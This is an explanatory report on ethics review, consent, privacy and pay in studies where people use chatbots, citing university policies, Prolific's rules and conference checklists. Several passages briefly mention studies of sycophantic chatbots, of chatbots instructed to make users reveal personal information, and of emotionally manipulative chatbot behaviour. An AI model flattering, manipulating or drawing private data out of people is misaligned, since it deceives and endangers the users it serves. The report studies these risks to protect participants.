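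China's general rules cover companies more directly. Its trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, apply to research that tests, surveys or observes people. Companies, like universities, are responsible for reviewing their own projects. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Minimal-risk projects can use a simplified procedure, but outside experts must carry out a second review of certain systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. That category might include some emotional-support chatbots, but the wording is unclear.

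### Companies without federal money or a university partner

An American company that pays for its own study of chatbot users is usually outside the Common Rule, even if the study is clearly research on human subjects. The rule's definition of an institution includes private ones, so a company that takes a federal research grant can come under it. If the company has no such federal connection, no federal agency will require a review board under this rule, regardless of how many people it surveys or whether it asks about satisfaction or personal matters such as divorce.

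Much of what companies do wouldn't count as research either. For instance, OpenAI A/B tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update to decide whether to release it. If a company ran the same comparison to learn how flattery affects people in general, the purpose would be different, but users would face the same risk. Companies therefore have good reason not to rely on the definition of research when they decide what needs a second opinion.

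There are several exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for studies of the medical products it regulates, which could apply to a chatbot sold for diagnosing illness. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency proposed bringing these rules closer to the Common Rule in 2022 but never finalised the change. The Common Rule also leaves stricter state laws in place. Maryland, for example, requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. Data-protection law applies to companies in Britain and the EU whether or not their studies count as research.

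When a company works with a university partner, the university's rules usually apply. If a professor helps design the questions and receives participants' identifiable answers, the professor's board will normally want to review the study. If the company has already collected the ratings and hands over an anonymous file, the board may decide that the professor isn't doing research on human subjects. This is the same loophole as with the crowdwork datasets, except that here the federal rule never covered the company's collection of the ratings.

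A company can also pay an independent board to review its plans. This is worth doing for studies of people in distress or of models deliberately made manipulative, even when nobody requires it. The company can also point to the review if a conference or journal later asks about ethics review.

### A platform's acceptance isn't ethics approval

Recruitment platforms check studies against their own terms, but this is separate from ethics review. Prolific serves both academic and commercial researchers. According to its guide to ethics applications, the institution's committee decides whether a study meets the institution's requirements. The guide doesn't make committee approval a condition of posting a study. Prolific has its own rules, such as a minimum rate of pay and a ban on asking participants for their names, home addresses or social media accounts, but a study can meet them all without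 being reviewed by an ethics committee.

Ohio University states that a platform's approval is no substitute for review by the university. It tells researchers to wait for the university's decision before they finalise the study on the platform. If the platform then requires a change, the researcher must get the university's approval before making it. The University of Pittsburgh may refuse to allow a particular platform for a study, and it forbids researchers to use Amazon's own survey tool because its privacy protection is weak.

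The University of Pennsylvania asks researchers to submit the advertisement shown to participants, the consent wording, the questionnaire and any pictures or videos. Researchers can also attach the model's outputs if these are fixed before the study. If participants will use a live chatbot, its replies don't exist yet, so it makes sense to send the ethics board the model's name and instructions, sample conversations on the study's topic, and a plan for what happens if the model gives a participant dangerous advice.

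## What do researchers owe participants, and do they provide it?

In any study of people, an ethics committee asks about consent, privacy, risk and pay. If participants use a language model, the committee also has to consider what the model might write and which companies will receive the participants' messages. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* describes questions about AI that the university added to its application form in May 2026. Researchers must name the tool, explain what data go into it and plan for mistakes in its output.

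UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* lists further concerns, including distress, emergencies, overreliance on the model, and model updates. Updates are awkward because a provider can change the model during a study, after the committee has approved the study based on sample conversations. Researchers can avoid this by using a dated version that the provider won't alter, if one is available.

### Telling people about the model and their messages

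*Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, tells researchers to inform participants about an AI tool if it interacts with them, handles their identifiable information or adds to their risks. According to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), the consent form should make clear that participants will talk to a language model and not a person, describe the risks, and explain how the researchers will store and use the data.

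In a live-chat study, a participant's message usually passes through the researchers' software to the company that runs the model. UC Irvine's *Artificial Intelligence + Human Research* treats an AI tool as an outside vendor, because the tool and its affiliates can save and reuse whatever they receive. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* requires researchers to name each vendor and the type of data they will send to it. A consent form that says only "the research team will keep your answers confidential" is misleading if a company also has a copy.

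Michigan and UCCS both want participants to know whether their data will train future models. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants were told their responses might be used to evaluate and improve large language models. Someone may be willing to rate a letter for a university but not to help a company build its next product, and McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, argues that people should be able to decline for that reason.

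For the deposit study, the consent form might include this:

> You will write a letter with a chatbot. It is a computer program, and some of what it writes may be wrong. Your messages will go to [company], which will keep them for [period] and [will / will not] use them to train its models. Please don't enter anyone's real name, address or account number.

If the study uses software to detect AI-written answers, the form should mention that too. Prolific offers wording that tells participants the software monitors actions such as copying, pasting and switching tabs.

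### What a chat log can reveal

Prolific's *Data protection and privacy* states that researchers are data controllers for any personal data they receive, which can include ratings linked to a participant's ID code. A data controller is legally responsible for how the data are used and must give participants a privacy notice. Ohio University suggests that researchers promise to delete the link between the code and the answers as soon as possible.

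Deleting the link doesn't help if the conversation itself identifies someone. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots instructed to draw out personal information, and found that people disclosed significantly more to them. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, but helping with a dispute over money still gives it good reason to ask about the person's home and finances.

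Researchers can limit how much data they collect. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants reviewed what a model could infer about them from their own ChatGPT histories. They chose a limited set of chats, and the study's software sent only those to OpenAI. The researchers never collected the chats and saw an inference only if the participant decided to share it.

A satisfaction study could likewise collect ratings and times without transcripts, but the researchers would struggle to find out why people were dissatisfied. If they keep the transcripts, they can give everyone the same fictional tenancy agreement, so that people have less reason to enter real names.

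Researchers also need to consider where transcripts go afterwards, because using an LLM judge to grade the conversations may mean sending them to a second company. Frostburg State University's *Generative AI Use Policy* allows this kind of analysis only with the ethics committee's approval, and typically only after researchers remove identifying details.

### Distressing replies and wrong advice

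For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers showed participants examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour. During the consent process, the researchers warned them that some scenarios might be misleading or emotionally manipulative. Participants could skip any scenario, and a moderator was there to help if they became upset. All of them read every scenario, which suggests the scenarios were tolerable, though some participants may have felt they ought to continue.

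A participant working alone at home has no moderator. McKee recommends testing models rigorously before a study and having a researcher available to answer messages while it runs. In a study about grief or abuse, it also makes sense to show the details of a support service on every page, because participants who leave early won't see the last page.

Wrong advice may not do harm until after the study ends. Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial imagined their symptoms for the study, but they might remember a chatbot's advice the next time they have a severe headache. People who choose their own topics, as in HUMAINE, may be asking about a problem they already have.

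Participants who are warned that chatbots make mistakes still don't know which part of an answer was wrong. In the medical trial, the researchers could show participants what the doctors recommended for each scenario. In the deposit study, the researchers could tell everyone about the dispute scheme that letter B leaves out. They should do this after collecting the ratings, so that the correction doesn't affect the ratings, but before a tenant has sent the letter.

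If experts don't check the answers until weeks later, researchers can still contact participants through Prolific's messaging service, which doesn't reveal names. To know whom to contact, they have to keep the link between ID codes and answers until the checking is finished. Deleting it earlier would better protect privacy but would prevent researchers from correcting any dangerous advice found later.

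### Stopping early and rejected work

Participants have the right to stop, but they can lose their pay if they do. These are Prolific's rules and Ohio University's description of how rejections affect a participant's standing.

| What happens | What the researcher must pay | Effect on the participant's standing |
|---|---|---|
| The participant finishes and the researcher approves | The full reward | None |
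| The participant doesn't qualify after screening questions | At least £0.10 ($0.14) | None stated |
| The participant leaves early and "returns" the study | Nothing | None |
| The participant runs out of time | Nothing | None |
| The researcher rejects the answers | Nothing | Many rejections can lead to removal from Prolific |

McKee argues that people who withdraw should still be paid for the time they spent. Prolific doesn't require this, but researchers can do it with a bonus payment. Paying them is particularly important when a study contains upsetting material, because a participant who has already spent twenty minutes may otherwise continue just to get paid.

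The minimum payment for screening, £0.10, is also low. At £6 an hour it covers one minute, so longer screening should pay more. If a researcher has to screen 5,000 people to find 100 tenants in a dispute, paying the other 4,900 the minimum costs £490 before fees.

Researchers can exclude someone's answers from the analysis without rejecting them on the platform, and Ohio University strongly encourages this. Prolific allows rejections for failed attention checks, very fast answers and signs of AI use, but only under specific conditions. Checks for AI-written answers also flag some honest people, so it would be unfair to withhold pay from everyone they flag. The University of Pennsylvania wants the consent form to mention attention checks and explain what could lead to a rejection.

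Withdrawing data is harder than leaving a study. Researchers can delete their own copy of a conversation, but they may not be able to delete the provider's copy or undo any training that used it. Michigan asks researchers to consider telling participants whether they can withdraw data once it has entered an AI system. McKee adds that researchers should state on the consent form when they will no longer be able to identify each participant's data.

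### Working out the hourly rate

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 ($8) an hour and recommends at least £9 ($12). Researchers set a fixed reward, and Prolific works out the hourly rate from the median time participants take. Müller and colleagues paid £3.75 for judging ten conversations about films. The median time was 23 minutes, so the rate was about £9.78 an hour.

Half the participants took at least that long, and anyone who needed more than 37.5 minutes earned less than £6 an hour. Prolific checks only the median, so it wouldn't catch this. Slow participants may include people reading in a second language, whose opinions the study may particularly need.

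If a study takes longer than expected, the hourly rate falls because the reward is fixed. In an example from Prolific, a researcher offers £2 for a study expected to take 20 minutes, which is £6 an hour. If the median turns out to be 40 minutes, the rate falls to £3. The researcher must then pay each participant another £2 to reach Prolific's minimum, and Prolific suspends the accounts of researchers who don't correct underpayment. Bonuses for good performance don't count towards the minimum. The length of a live chat is easy to underestimate because researchers trying out their own study already know what to type. A pilot with real participants gives a better estimate.

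NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also sets a pay standard. Under its code of ethics, people who do data collection or other labour should get at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduces this rule. In the UK, the minimum wage has been £12.71 an hour for people aged 21 and over since April 2026, well above Prolific's recommended £9. A British team would therefore need to pay about £4.87 for 23 minutes.

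Low pay can also bias the results. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025), which suggests paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for 30-minute studies to avoid attracting only a narrow group of people. Both figures are above the $12 that Prolific recommends. McKee favours a living wage, but warns that very high pay can tempt people into risky studies that aren't in their interests.

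### When the source of a text was hidden

Researchers sometimes hide where a text came from because knowing would affect the ratings. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, for example, readers compared excerpts without knowing which one a model had written. Hiding the source is fairly harmless if participants know that models wrote some of the texts, but it is more serious to let someone who has described a real bereavement believe that a person wrote the sympathetic reply.

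*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs* calls for explicit approval from an ethics committee before researchers conceal the use of a language model. The University of Pennsylvania asks researchers to submit the text of the debriefing, the explanation participants receive afterwards, and to state in the consent form that the study withholds something. In the study of chatbots that drew out personal information, the researchers explained the full purpose only at the end. Such a debriefing should also let people withdraw their data, since they shared it without knowing why the chatbot was asking.

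McKee recommends debriefing participants as soon as data collection is complete. Researchers may want to delay because people who have finished could tell others about the study. McKee describes how Stanley Milgram, whose participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks, left some of them without a debriefing partly because of this worry. Online participants have forums where news of a study can spread quickly. Researchers could wait until the study closes to reveal minor details, such as which company's model wrote a letter, but they should correct anything upsetting or dangerous at the end of each person's session. They also need to message people who left early.

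### Do Washington's concerns about Prolific still stand?

The University of Washington's privacy and procurement offices have "major concerns" about Prolific's terms of service and use of data, according to *Prolific user agreement*, a page on the website of the university's engineering college. Prolific had not accepted the university's standard vendor terms or signed a data privacy agreement. The college's researchers may use the platform if their department's chair approves and they first sign a form acknowledging the risks.

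The notice is undated, but the college still posts it and the disagreement remains. Prolific says it can't accept customers' standard terms and will consider only very limited changes to its own. It also says it doesn't need a data processing agreement, because it uses account data for its own purposes and study answers normally go to separate survey software. That may be correct under British law, but Washington still doesn't have the agreement it wanted. The argument also doesn't cover Prolific's own survey tool, which gives the company access to participants' answers.

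Universities also worry about their own liability. The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse's *Assumption of Risk Agreement* (2022) warned that Prolific could change its terms at any time and that a researcher might be sued personally. Neither university reports that Prolific has misused participants' data, but researchers should check their university's position before promising participants any particular protection.

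### What conferences ask authors to report

NeurIPS asks authors who used crowdsourcing or human subjects whether their paper includes the full instructions, any relevant screenshots and details of pay. It also asks whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether a review board or its equivalent approved the study.

The entry in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), for example, names the departmental committee at Ben-Gurion University that approved the study, explains why the risk was minimal, and reports consent, a right to withdraw and pay of £9 an hour. Neither NeurIPS question covers which companies received participants' messages, so authors can answer both fully without naming them.

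The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing conferences, has a checklist with five items on human participants. They cover the instructions; recruitment and whether the pay was adequate; consent and the use of data; ethics approval; and participants' demographics. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, one of these conferences. Authors answered "yes" to these five items much less often than to most others.

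Jinnath and Zhao treat this as poor compliance, but they count "not applicable" against authors, even though many papers have no human participants. More worryingly, when main-track authors answered "no" to an item that required a reason, 44.9% gave ten words or fewer, or nothing. This figure covers the whole checklist, though, and a short reason can be a good one.

### What papers actually report

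McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, used a language model to search 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. The model identified 838 that involved collecting new data from people.

| What the paper reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both, weighted by number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
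| Pay | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

The combined figures don't show the large gap between the conferences. NeurIPS already had a checklist in 2021, which may explain part of the gap, but the conferences also publish different kinds of research. McKee only spot-checked the model's work, so the percentages are approximate.

A paper that doesn't mention consent may still describe a study that obtained it. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. After Besançon exposed ethics problems in others' medical research, publishers and institutions investigated some of his own papers that lacked approval details. The investigations cleared the papers because the researchers had followed whatever procedures existed but hadn't reported doing so. Reconstructing the old rules took a lot of time.

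Besançon and Isenberg checked papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation. Of the 189 papers with human participants, 26 (13.8%) reported both ethics approval and consent, and only six of those also gave an approval number. The publisher requires authors to report approval and consent or explain their absence, so the reporting was poor even if the studies were sound.

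*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent audit for studies of model outputs. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks but annotators' training for only 18.7%, and they often left out pay. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than those that used them to build datasets. Reporting improved over the period, but it didn't jump when ACL introduced its checklist in 2022, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

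None of these newer audits repeats McKee's measurements at NeurIPS and AAAI, so they can't show whether reporting there has improved. Some missing details matter more than others. If a paper names Prolific but omits the pay, readers can at least assume that the platform's minimum applied. They can't infer what the consent form said or which company kept the conversations. Authors could publish the consent form with the paper, name the company, and state how long it keeps messages and whether it may train on them.
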